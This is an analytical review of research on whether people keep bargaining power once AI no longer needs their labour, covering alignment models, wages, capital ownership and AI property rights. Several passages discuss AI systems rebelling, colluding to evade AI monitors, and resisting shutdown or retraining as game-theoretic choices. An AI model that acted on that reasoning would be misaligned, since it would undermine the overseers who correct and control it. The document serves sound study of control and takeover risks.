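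The exact figures mean little, since alpha depends on the units used for the AI's output and people's well-being, but the trend matters. In the first three rows, the required alpha keeps moving towards 1, which is perfect alignment, because a more capable AI gives up more and more to support people. It stops rising if human productivity keeps pace, because people then need less and less support.

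Mohseni accepts this. The claim that people would need almost perfect alignment depends on what the paper calls the premise of insatiable goals. This premise is that, as AI becomes more capable, the value of extra resources to it grows without limit relative to their value to people at the baseline. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Where the AI was highly independent and powerful and people had much to lose, the median alpha required was 0.984 if the value of the AI's goals grew with capability and 0.511 if it did not.

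A reasonable argument for the premise is that an AI with almost any open-ended goal could use more resources. But developers may be able to influence how much an AI wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. In its main example, an AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast wealth, and that there is a 51% chance people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A $394 offer is enough to keep it from rebelling, because money beyond that hardly matters to it.

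Paying AI systems discourages rebellion partly because rebellion might fail. Forethought acknowledges that an AI almost certain of success would rebel anyway. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems harmless things they want, such as high scores. It acknowledges that this approach has a similar limit once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people.

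In Mohseni's model, an AI that could take everything without risk and still slightly preferred more would leave people nothing unless it cared about them a little. But if its goals were nearly satisfied, a little care could be enough. The problem is then much easier than the first three rows suggest, provided that developers can build such an AI and that it stays that way.

Two complications make the requirement stricter. First, an AI might learn to care about a measurable stand-in for well-being, such as people's ratings of its answers. If only half of the stand-in responded to their actual well-being, an alpha of 0.9 would work like one of about 0.82. Second, people may want to keep the power to correct the AI. Even an AI that wanted few resources could resist correction because it might stop the AI from achieving its goals. To keep that power, people would need the AI to care about them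 to some extent.

### Who gets the benefit of being needed

So far, people have been a single party in the model, but in practice they compete with each other. Suppose an AI system needs an input that any of several identical groups could supply. If one group asks for more than its fallback, another can offer to supply the input for slightly less. The price falls until the supplier gets only its fallback, however much the system needs the input.

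People get more than that only if they control a chokepoint, an input that others need and can't get elsewhere. A union that includes every supplier can create one.

Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of the population controls the computing supply chain. This elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until theta passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs an alpha of 0.81 when theta is 0.5. The gap depends on assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more if bargaining failed. If they had the elite's figures for both, they would need no care when theta is 0.5.

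The first assumption is plausible, but the example includes no estimate of how large the gap would be. It still illustrates why a country could appear to have leverage over AI when only the owners of a few firms had it.

### Which AI systems spread

The AI side is not really one party either. Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and some variants spread more than others. Mohseni considers what happens if variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that cares about people then spreads less than one that doesn't, because it gives away resources that the other keeps.

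Suppose caring variants leave people a fifth of the resources. Uncaring variants will spread unless they lose at least a fifth of theirs, on average, to penalties. If monitors take half the resources of each uncaring variant they catch, they must catch at least 40% of uncaring variants to prevent this.

Monitoring gets harder if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, since uncaring variants would not report one another. Suppose monitoring would catch 80% of them if every monitor were reliable. Uncaring variants would then die out if they started below half of the population, but take over if they started above half.

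One trustworthy AI would not solve this problem. When several AI systems care about people, each would prefer the others to provide the resources people need. The most generous systems would give the most and grow the slowest, so control of resources would shift to the less generous ones.

The weakest assumption is that keeping more resources makes a variant spread. At present, companies decide which models to copy, and they may drop one that customers dislike or regulators object to. Mohseni counts such decisions as penalties and compares them to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce. These penalties would protect people only if companies could recognise an uncaring system and were willing to give up the profit it made. The danger would be greater if AI systems controlled their own copying, or if companies selected them mainly for profit.

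### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal partners in biology have stayed together. The best-known example is mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy in most species. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which put the host in control, but they have lasted more than a billion years.

Mohseni replies that a weak partner lasts either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction. A partner that is no longer needed can disappear, as mitochondria did in *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animals' guts. Mitochondria normally help cells make small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for making these clusters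 another way, probably before it lost its mitochondria. The evidence for this order is that its closest relative has both the replacement genes and a reduced form of mitochondrion.

That sequence supports Mohseni's argument, but the case is very unusual. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* describes *Monocercomonoides exilis* as the only organism conclusively shown to have lost its mitochondria completely, though its group of about 140 species may all have done the same. Many other microbes that live without much oxygen keep reduced mitochondria, including some that no longer supply energy. A host can apparently stop needing a partner for its main job and still need it for something else. People might likewise remain necessary for a few tasks after AI had taken over most of their work, but those tasks might require few people and the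 terms offered to them could be poor.

Domesticated animals are a less comforting example. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Animals that people still want can be numerous, but people decide how they live and breed. People in that position would survive on AI's terms, which is what those who hope for mutualism want to avoid.

The comparison with horses is limited because horses could not foresee being replaced by tractors, own the farms or vote on what would happen to them. People can try to secure better terms while they still have bargaining power, although a promise made now may be hard to enforce later.

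### An AI that is rich or uninterested

In the last row of the table, people need just 0.2% of the resources to match their pre-AI baseline. Mohseni agrees that growth can make the share people need this small, but an AI that doesn't care about them would have no reason to give them even that. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need.

This reply is right about an AI with an alpha of exactly zero. But an AI or an owner with even modest goodwill might easily accept such a small loss, so the case for pessimism depends on almost no goodwill or on an appetite for resources that grows very fast.

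An AI that needed nothing from people might also leave them alone. If it could get everything it wanted without taking what they had, they would keep their baseline even though mutualism had ended. Mohseni agrees. People would be harmed only if the AI wanted the same resources they did. It could get those resources without violence by outbidding people, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Mutualism under governance

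Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic about mutualism but does not expect it to last by itself. The paper proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which both sides benefit while institutions keep AI's development within limits and make its actions reversible. It assumes that AI depends on people for data, energy, maintenance, legal permission and public acceptance.

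Chakraborty simulates how human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict affect one another. A coexistence index measures whether the first three stay high while conflict stays low. The index is 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. The last score is low partly because strict rules slow AI development, which counts toward the index.

The model's outcome depends heavily on where it starts. Across a grid of starting levels for AI development and governance, 52.5% of starting points led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. Most of the bad outcomes began with AI already highly developed. These percentages are shares of the chosen grid, so they are not probabilities for the real world.

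The simulation is weak evidence that governance would work, because its equations are written so that governance reduces conflict and cooperation benefits both sides. Chakraborty presents the simulation as a test of the theory's internal consistency and notes that it leaves out strategic behaviour and hidden information. It therefore doesn't cover a powerful AI company that lobbies its regulator or an AI that deceives its monitors.

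Governance can still be useful in Mohseni's model. Penalties can stop uncaring variants from spreading, and strong institutions can make mistreating people less advantageous. Mohseni and Chakraborty disagree about what would sustain those institutions. Chakraborty assumes that AI needs people for energy, maintenance and permission, whereas Mohseni asks what happens when that need disappears. If AI systems ran the power stations and repaired the machines, people would have little left to withhold except permission, and withholding it would matter only if someone could still enforce the refusal.

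## The view that people will stay needed

Mohseni's model describes what would follow if AI stopped depending on people, but some economists and computer scientists doubt this will happen. They expect AI to spread slowly, new kinds of work to keep appearing, or customers to still prefer people for some services. Others think most people could have well-paid jobs even though machines might become better than people at everything.

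### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". They compare AI to electricity, so a "normal" technology can still be a major one. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI changes society only when people put it to use, which takes much longer than building it. Companies have to turn a model into a useful product, workers have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

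The last of these steps is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. They took 40 years to learn how to lay out the whole factory around an assembly line, with power wherever they needed it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan says reorganising work around AI will also take decades and has hardly begun. He estimates that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. AI has not reduced the rest, which includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. He expects many professionals to become like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

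He also thinks unreliability holds AI back. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, but much less so if any task might fail.

This argument is good support for expecting a slow transition, which would give people longer to bargain while they still have leverage. It is weaker support for the claim that people will always be needed, because a crane needs an operator only until someone builds one that runs itself safely. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to slow it down. A new medical treatment, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. But a delay gives workers leverage only if they supply what is needed to end it.

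Economists would call the crane operator a complement to the crane, because the machine makes the operator's work more valuable. Mohseni quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote in 2022 that when AI complements people, they "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". The worker in the earlier example was in this position when machines doubled the pair's output and the worker's pay rose to 72.5. But a company has no particular reason to keep things that way, and it will probably automate the operator's job if doing so costs less than the operator's wage.

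### New tasks

People have automated work for centuries without running out of it. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that nobody worked in digital media marketing or as a dance therapist in 1950. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that innovation creates new tasks for people while automation takes over old ones. If this continued indefinitely, AI might always depend on people.

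Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. A machine with all of these abilities could do the new job as soon as the job appeared. Earlier machines could usually do only a few things, so new tasks went to people almost by default.

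A reader commenting on *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, by jesswhittles, objects that nobody can list human abilities in advance. Reading would not have been on the list 10,000 years ago, and nobody knew that almost everyone could drive until there were cars. This is a fair challenge to Korinek and Suh, who assume that the basic ingredients of work never change.

However, an endless supply of harder tasks might not be enough. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that high wages give companies a reason to automate whatever work people have moved on to. New tasks would therefore have to appear faster than AI learned to do them. Falling wages would weaken the incentive to automate, so people might keep a good deal of work at modest pay.

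### Services that people want from people

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might keep for humans even when machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers.

A strong enough preference for human service could support wages indefinitely. If a tenth of all spending went to services that customers valued only when a person provided them, workers would receive up to that tenth, no matter how capable machines became.

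Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists, has perfect knowledge of the patient and is available at any hour. Few people might insist on a human instead, and even fewer would refuse a better doctor for their sick child because it was a machine. Korinek and Suh add that robots may become hard to tell from people, and that keeping human judges would be hard to justify if AI judges were clearly fairer. The preference seems most likely to last where customers pay largely for the person, as in live performance.

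Customers also need money to pay for human service, a point Drago and Laine made about parents who want a human teacher but no longer earn wages. If most income went to a few owners, the market for human service would depend on what those owners liked.

Governments could reserve work for people regardless of what customers prefer. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up nearly all of what it could have produced.

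### Comparative advantage

All these arguments depend on there being some work that machines cannot do, have not yet taken over or are not welcome to do. Smith's main argument relies instead on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose an hour of AI time produces 100 reports or 20 lessons, and an hour of human time produces one report or one lesson. The AI is far better at both, but in the three minutes it takes to give a lesson, it could write five reports. A person who gives a lesson gives up only one report. People should therefore teach while the AI writes. Each time a person stops writing a report to give a lesson the AI would have given, the economy has the same number of lessons and four more reports.

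This shows what people should do, but not what they will earn. If human and AI lessons are equally good, nobody will pay more for a human lesson than an AI lesson costs, so the price of AI time limits the teacher's pay.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Cost of an AI report | Cost of an AI lesson, and the most a human teacher can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| $150 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
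| $1,000 | $10 | $50 |

People have a comparative advantage in teaching in every row, but they earn enough to live on in only some rows. Someone who needs $60 a day and teaches for eight hours has to earn $7.50 an hour, so AI time must cost at least $150 an hour.

Low pay in dollars matters less when people are buying things that AI makes. At the maximum wage, an hour of teaching buys five reports in every row of the table. The danger is that food, housing and energy might not become cheaper along with AI.

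Smith expects AI time to stay valuable because computing power will always be limited. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, while a human doctor could provide $200 worth. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour, it should be used for engineering, and the doctor should treat the patient. When technologists tell him that computing will become extremely cheap, he replies that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for it.

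Smith is right that computing would never become worthless, but that is not enough to keep a doctor's pay high. If computing earned much more than it cost to supply, companies would build more of it until the gap closed. Korinek and Suh find that computing may earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, but eventually earns about the same as other capital. The price of AI time would then depend largely on the cost of chips and electricity, and the doctor's pay would be less secure than it was while computing was scarce.

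When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he clarified that he had meant plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible, not guaranteed, and that they depended on limits that applied to AI but not to people. He now presents the essay as a case for some restriction on the energy and land that data centres can use. In the table, this would raise the price of AI time and move the teacher down the rows. The teacher's pay would still buy five reports, but it would buy more food and housing. A government would have to be willing to impose the restriction on AI companies.

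### The comparison with horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. They were better at pulling things than at anything else, and people still got rid of most of them once engines arrived. If an engine could do a horse's daily work for $2 and keeping the horse cost $3 a day, the owner would do better to sell the horse, whatever its comparative advantage.

Smith notes that the main problems for horses were the valuable city land their stables took up and the amount of human care they needed, not food, which was becoming cheaper. He thinks the equivalent for people would be energy. If owners of AI could easily turn energy into more computing power, they might outbid everyone else for energy, as Kulveit and colleagues also fear.

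He gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen. The first is that making computing power takes more than energy. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little. This suggests that chip-making has bottlenecks of its own, but AI might remove some of them by designing better factories.

The second is that governments would probably step in before letting people starve. This is the most important difference between people and horses, but it depends on people having some power over their government. Smith himself mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which cash crops are thought to have made worse. India was under British rule at the time, and the people who starved could not vote their government out.

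### Korinek and Suh's model

The economists Korinek and Suh have also modelled wages under full automation. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks each year. In their model, the economy needs every kind of task. At first automation raises wages, because capital is plentiful and using it for more tasks makes the economy more productive. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. Eventually this outweighs the productivity gain, and wages start to fall.

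Once the tasks that only people can do are too few to occupy all workers, some have to compete directly with machines, which holds everyone's pay down to what capital earns for the same work. If capital can do ten times as much work as people can, pay reaches this floor once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do roughly 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

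In the long run, wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, machines eventually reach it and wages fall to their minimum, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Faster automation leaves people with fewer tasks, while more investment makes their remaining work more valuable.

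The table shows the long-run results with the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations. The first three rows cover scenarios with no limit to complexity.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of output per year | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Grow 2% a year | Settles above zero |
| 12% | 18% | Grow 12% a year | Falls towards zero |
| More than 18% | 18% | Fall to the floor | Falls towards zero |
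| Machines can do every task | 18% | Fall to the floor | Falls towards zero |

In the second row, workers get richer every year while their share of the economy falls towards zero. Korinek and Suh's formal result gives a labour share of one in this case, but their growth rates imply a share of zero, because wages grow by 12% while output grows by 18%.

Two additions to the model change the outlook for wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall to their floor even if there are always tasks left for people. In a simulation where a tenth of income goes to this resource, wages peak after about ten years, even though only 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. But if AI speeds up technological progress, the floor rises. Workers could then become better off again after a collapse in wages, although their share of income would still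 shrink.

### Restrepo's model

In Restrepo's model, wages move towards the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed amount. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

Restrepo explains why AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside it. Comparative advantage might suggest that AI would take some of this work and leave the rest to people. That division could not last, because the AI's part would keep expanding as computing power grew, while the human part would stay about the same size and hold everything else back.

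Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may never be automated". Fortune (2026) reported this more strongly, as a finding that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough. The reason is less reassuring than it sounds, since in Restrepo's model companies leave this work to people because enough people are available to do it for less than the computing would cost.

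Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. He imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they did before AGI. If they were adding less than that in the wider economy, the move would increase total output. But moving workers cannot increase output in an economy that already uses them efficiently, so average pay outside the zone must be at least as high as the old wage.

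The result applies to the total, so people with a rare skill could still lose heavily if AI learned to copy it. It also assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and might have to compete with data centres for them. Restrepo answers that the sum of wages and returns from land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that sum could rise even if wages fell, which would favour landowners over tenants.

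The comparison is also with an economy that has no computing. Korinek and Suh's wage floor is similar, because it equals the wage people would earn in their model without automation. Machines have already helped to raise today's wages, so neither result rules out a large fall from that level.

Restrepo's forecast is much bleaker for labour's share of national income than for wages. Wages stop keeping up with output, so the share falls towards zero as computing expands. If computers could do 99 times as much work as the whole population, people would earn at most 1% of national income from their work.

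### Having work without having leverage

A worker whose pay equals the cost of a replacement has a job but almost no leverage, because the employer loses nothing when the worker leaves. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". If people earned 1% of total income in his fully automated economy, a strike by half of them would reduce output by about 0.5%.

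The labour share alone does not show how much leverage people have. In the scenario in the second row of Korinek and Suh's table, workers might also earn just 1% of income, but production would stop if they all stopped working, because they would still do tasks that machines could not. In Restrepo's economy, a complete strike would reduce output by only about 1%.

Even in the better case, only a few people might have this leverage. Korinek and Suh consider a case where workers differ in the hardest task they can do. A shrinking minority keeps the work that machines cannot do and earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the minimum. In that case, only the minority could stop production.

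Supporting the majority's income would not restore their influence. jesswhittles argues that giving people without jobs enough money to live on is very different from giving them power, and suggests asking which jobs people should keep so that humanity stays in control, perhaps those in politics and infrastructure. These need not be the jobs that employ the most people or pay the best. A human judge or power-station operator could refuse an order even if a machine could do the job better. But if that person was employed only because the law required a human, a government that wanted the order obeyed could change the law.

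## The view that ownership and law will protect people who no longer work

People whose work nobody needs might still live well on what they own, as retired people with savings already do. Courts enforce their contracts, so tenants pay them rent and borrowers pay them interest whether or not anyone needs the retirees' labour.

In a 2009 blog post quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country that respects their property. Hanson thought that in a very rich world people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place, though not a central one.

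Suppose someone has $400,000 in shares that return 5%, or $20,000 a year. Full automation could push returns much higher, because new machines would no longer need workers to run them. At 20%, the same shares bring in $80,000. If the owner spends a quarter of the income each year and reinvests the rest, annual spending rises from $20,000 to about $327,000 after 20 years. In an economy growing 20% a year, the owner's share of the total would fall by more than half over the same period. If prices held steady, that would matter little to the owner, who could buy about 16 times as much as at the start.

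Hanson's argument requires robots to use the same law with people as they use among themselves. If they do, an AI that seized a pensioner's shares would weaken the rules that protect its own property. This gives AIs a reason for restraint, but legal systems can protect one group's property and not another's. For centuries English common law enforced men's property rights while giving husbands control of most of what their wives owned.

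Someone also has to enforce the law. Mohseni argues that if the enforcer is an AI, people depend on how much it cares about them or on limits built into it, so this moves the alignment problem to the enforcer without solving it. The problem might become smaller, since people would need to trust only the enforcers and not every AI, but the enforcers would have to be strong enough to restrain the other AIs.

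### Who would own the machines

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth to retire on or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Tools need workers to use them, so as owners accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and workers' wages rose. Trammell and Patel compare this to a few people who own all the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones. The owners end up with far more water to sell, but its price collapses and everyone else benefits. Once robots can do all the work, extra robots stay useful without more workers, so accumulating capital no longer limits inequality in this way.

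Inequality would then depend mainly on who owned capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

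However, the mix of assets differs. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and houses do not help build robots. Company shares are more useful for that, but their ownership is concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 or higher. The table uses Trammell and Patel's figures for who owns American public companies to show what each group would receive per household, as a multiple of today's average income, if all income were distributed in proportion to share ownership.

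| Households by wealth | Part of all shares they own | Economy the same size | Economy 10 times larger | Economy 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 54 | 540 | 5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 | 43 | 433 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |

This calculation is crude, since it leaves out taxes and every other kind of asset. But by this calculation, the economy would have to grow fiftyfold before the bottom half averaged what an average household gets today. Even that average is misleading, because 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and people without shares would get nothing from them however much the economy grew.

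Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. If workers no longer mattered to production, a country's income would depend largely on how much capital it started with.

### Whether the gap would keep growing

Inequality can grow even when everyone earns the same return on their investments, because some people reinvest more of it than others. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that inequality would freeze, since everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so fortunes would grow at the same rate. But if two people start with the same wealth and both earn 20% a year, and one reinvests nine tenths of the return while the other reinvests half, the first is about 33 times richer after 50 years.

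Trammell and Patel doubt that small savers would earn the same returns as large investors, who can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. AI might make it easier to pool small savings, but they think the gap in returns is unlikely to close completely.

They conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Giving people only an income would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, in a few hands. But investors can respond to a country's tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose they hold equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one country raises its tax and they put all new investment in the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital in roughly a decade at a 5% return,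 or in less than a year at a 100% return.

Other economists have questioned parts of this argument. Tom Holden pointed out that a consumption tax could also even out after-tax incomes. Trammell and Patel agreed, but replied that a flat consumption tax would still let ownership become completely concentrated. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found that the argument mixes several easily confused questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax.

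In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell later acknowledged that the case for a vanishing labour share was "too quick", because concertgoers pay partly for a human performer.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) support the policy conclusion in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their framework, once AI can do all essential tasks, computing hardware and robots become the scarce input and their owners' income approaches all of national income. Only policies that target this ownership, or the income from it, would then reduce inequality. Growiec et al. also observe that it makes no difference to a country's own people whether the income they do not receive goes to foreigners or to independent AI systems.

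### Owners who do not run what they own

The forecast that today's rich will inherit everything assumes that people will keep owning the AI. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied, in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, that AI systems would probably end up with the capital and people's share would fall to roughly zero. The comment relies on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), which argues that people would lose their dominant position even if they owned everything at the start and nobody broke the law.

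One reason is that the valuable kinds of capital would change. People who own most of today's land and companies might not own much of what becomes valuable next. Buying a little of everything might not solve this, because most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms. Outsiders often cannot buy shares in those firms, sometimes because the firms grow so fast that they hardly need outside money.

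Owners would also not collect everything their capital produced. Suppose people own a data centre and charge independent AI agents $10 an hour for computing. An agent that earns $15 in that hour keeps $5. To collect that $5, the owners would have to know what each agent could earn, which is hard in a new and fast-changing industry.

Beren argues that even a small, repeated loss of ownership is fatal because it compounds. If people start out owning the whole economy and lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they own 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. They could still be very rich. If the economy grew 10% each round, their wealth after 100 rounds would be about 5,000 times what it was at the start. Beren agrees that living standards would probably rise a lot, but is mainly concerned about power.

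People's losses keep compounding only if nothing flows back to them. Suppose 1% of what people own passes to AI systems each round, while taxes or rents return 0.25% of what AI systems own. If the wealth of both groups otherwise grows at the same rate, people's share of the total settles at 20%. A steady loss therefore need not leave people with nothing, as long as someone can still make AI systems pay those taxes or rents.

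It also matters whether an AI can keep what it earns. The law currently treats AI systems as property, so their earnings belong to their owners. Any wealth that existing owners lose would then go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. Trammell and Patel expect even this transfer to stop eventually. New entrepreneurs have regularly become richer than the holders of old fortunes, but a family could own an AI entrepreneur and pass it on. Much of the disagreement with Beren is about whether AI systems would be owners or property.

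Beren's point about control is stronger because it holds either way. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, who know the company better and have more reason to pay attention. AI managers would also think faster than their shareholders and coordinate more easily with one another. People could keep all their shares but still lose the ability to direct the companies, perhaps long before they lost any wealth.

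Income from shares depends partly on control over companies, although many people with pension funds have little control today and don't seem to miss it. When a company keeps its profits to reinvest them, its shareholders have to judge whether that is wise or whether the managers are serving themselves. They can't judge this if they don't understand the business. They could hire AI auditors, but then they would have to trust the auditors.

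### What happened to the landowners

Beren's main evidence is the European aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. They seemed well placed to finance the factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had little or no influence.

A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that aristocrats were individuals, not a single class defending its position. Some became industrialists and made a great deal of money. This is fair, but the aristocracy as a whole still declined, and the hope is that ownership will protect humanity as a whole.

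British history only partly fits the comparison. Landowners kept much of their wealth and power through a century of industrial growth, helped by coal royalties and rents in growing towns. They declined much faster after the 1870s, as cheap imported grain pushed down farm rents. Parliament also introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894 and ended the House of Lords' veto over most laws in 1911. Politics therefore caused much of the decline, and by then many workers could vote. Some families with land in valuable locations, such as the Grosvenors in central London, are still among the richest in the country.

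The Russian aristocracy is a more worrying precedent for Hanson's retirees. Russian landowners lost their estates after the 1917 revolution because a new government stopped recognising their property, and investing in something else inside the country would not have protected them.

An AI that anyone can copy would also have less bargaining power than industrialists had. Beren notes that industrialists could keep much of what they produced because few people had their skills, while landowners competed to rent to them. Medieval landlords had got more from their tenants because tenants were plentiful. After plague killed a large part of England's population in 1348 and 1349, labourers' pay rose despite laws meant to hold it down. Copies of an AI would be plentiful, as medieval tenants were before the plague, and competition between them would push their earnings down towards the cost of the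 computing they used, leaving more for whoever owned the computers.

On balance, the history is stronger evidence that people would lose control than that they would become poor. Beren similarly suggests that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did centuries ago.

### Giving AI systems property of their own

Beren wants to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AI systems trade on their own account in order to protect people. It would give them the rights companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm.

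Salib and Goldstein start from an AI whose goals only partly match its owner's. If the overlap is 40% and a replacement would offer 80%, the owner has good reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives people reason to use more force. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

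Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Attacking is always better, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now suppose peace also allows trade worth 4 to each side. Peace is then worth 7, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked should still attack, because 1 is better than 0. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, but each also has to believe that the other will keep it.

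Salib and Goldstein consider simpler measures and reject them. Threatening to punish an AI adds little deterrence if it already expects people to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off is hard to believe, since people might break the promise as AI became more capable. A contract not to destroy each other would not work either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, and a long series of such deals can be worth more than winning a war. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many assume, because of comparative advantage. But Mohseni points out that they exclude AI systems that need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking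 them. In the example, trade has to be worth more than 2 to the AI for peace to be its better option.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett adds that people would lose little by granting these rights if AI turned out to share their goals, since it could donate its income to them. A commenter objected that an AI will look for ways around any law that stands between it and something it wants. An AI that owned property might still profit from secretly starting a pandemic if it was unlikely to get caught. Barnett replied that few goals require breaking the law for its own sake, and that people with very different values mostly live together peacefully. The commenter attributed this to people's strong desire to fit in, which an AI may not share. This is a serious objection to relying on property rights alone, though a court can fine an AI only if it owns something.

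### Companies that people own and AI runs

To fine an AI system, a court first has to identify it, which is difficult because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and it could act only by using a digital certificate that identified it.

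The AI managers would have reason to share the certificate carefully, because a system with different goals could use it to spend the company's money or computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go out of business, leaving those that pursue consistent goals and respond to fines.

This arrangement would partly answer Beren's worry, since the wealth would legally belong to people. But Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of its senior AI managers, which they see as useful because it gives courts a stable target. The owners would face a harder form of a familiar problem, because their companies would mostly pursue the managers' aims instead of their own.

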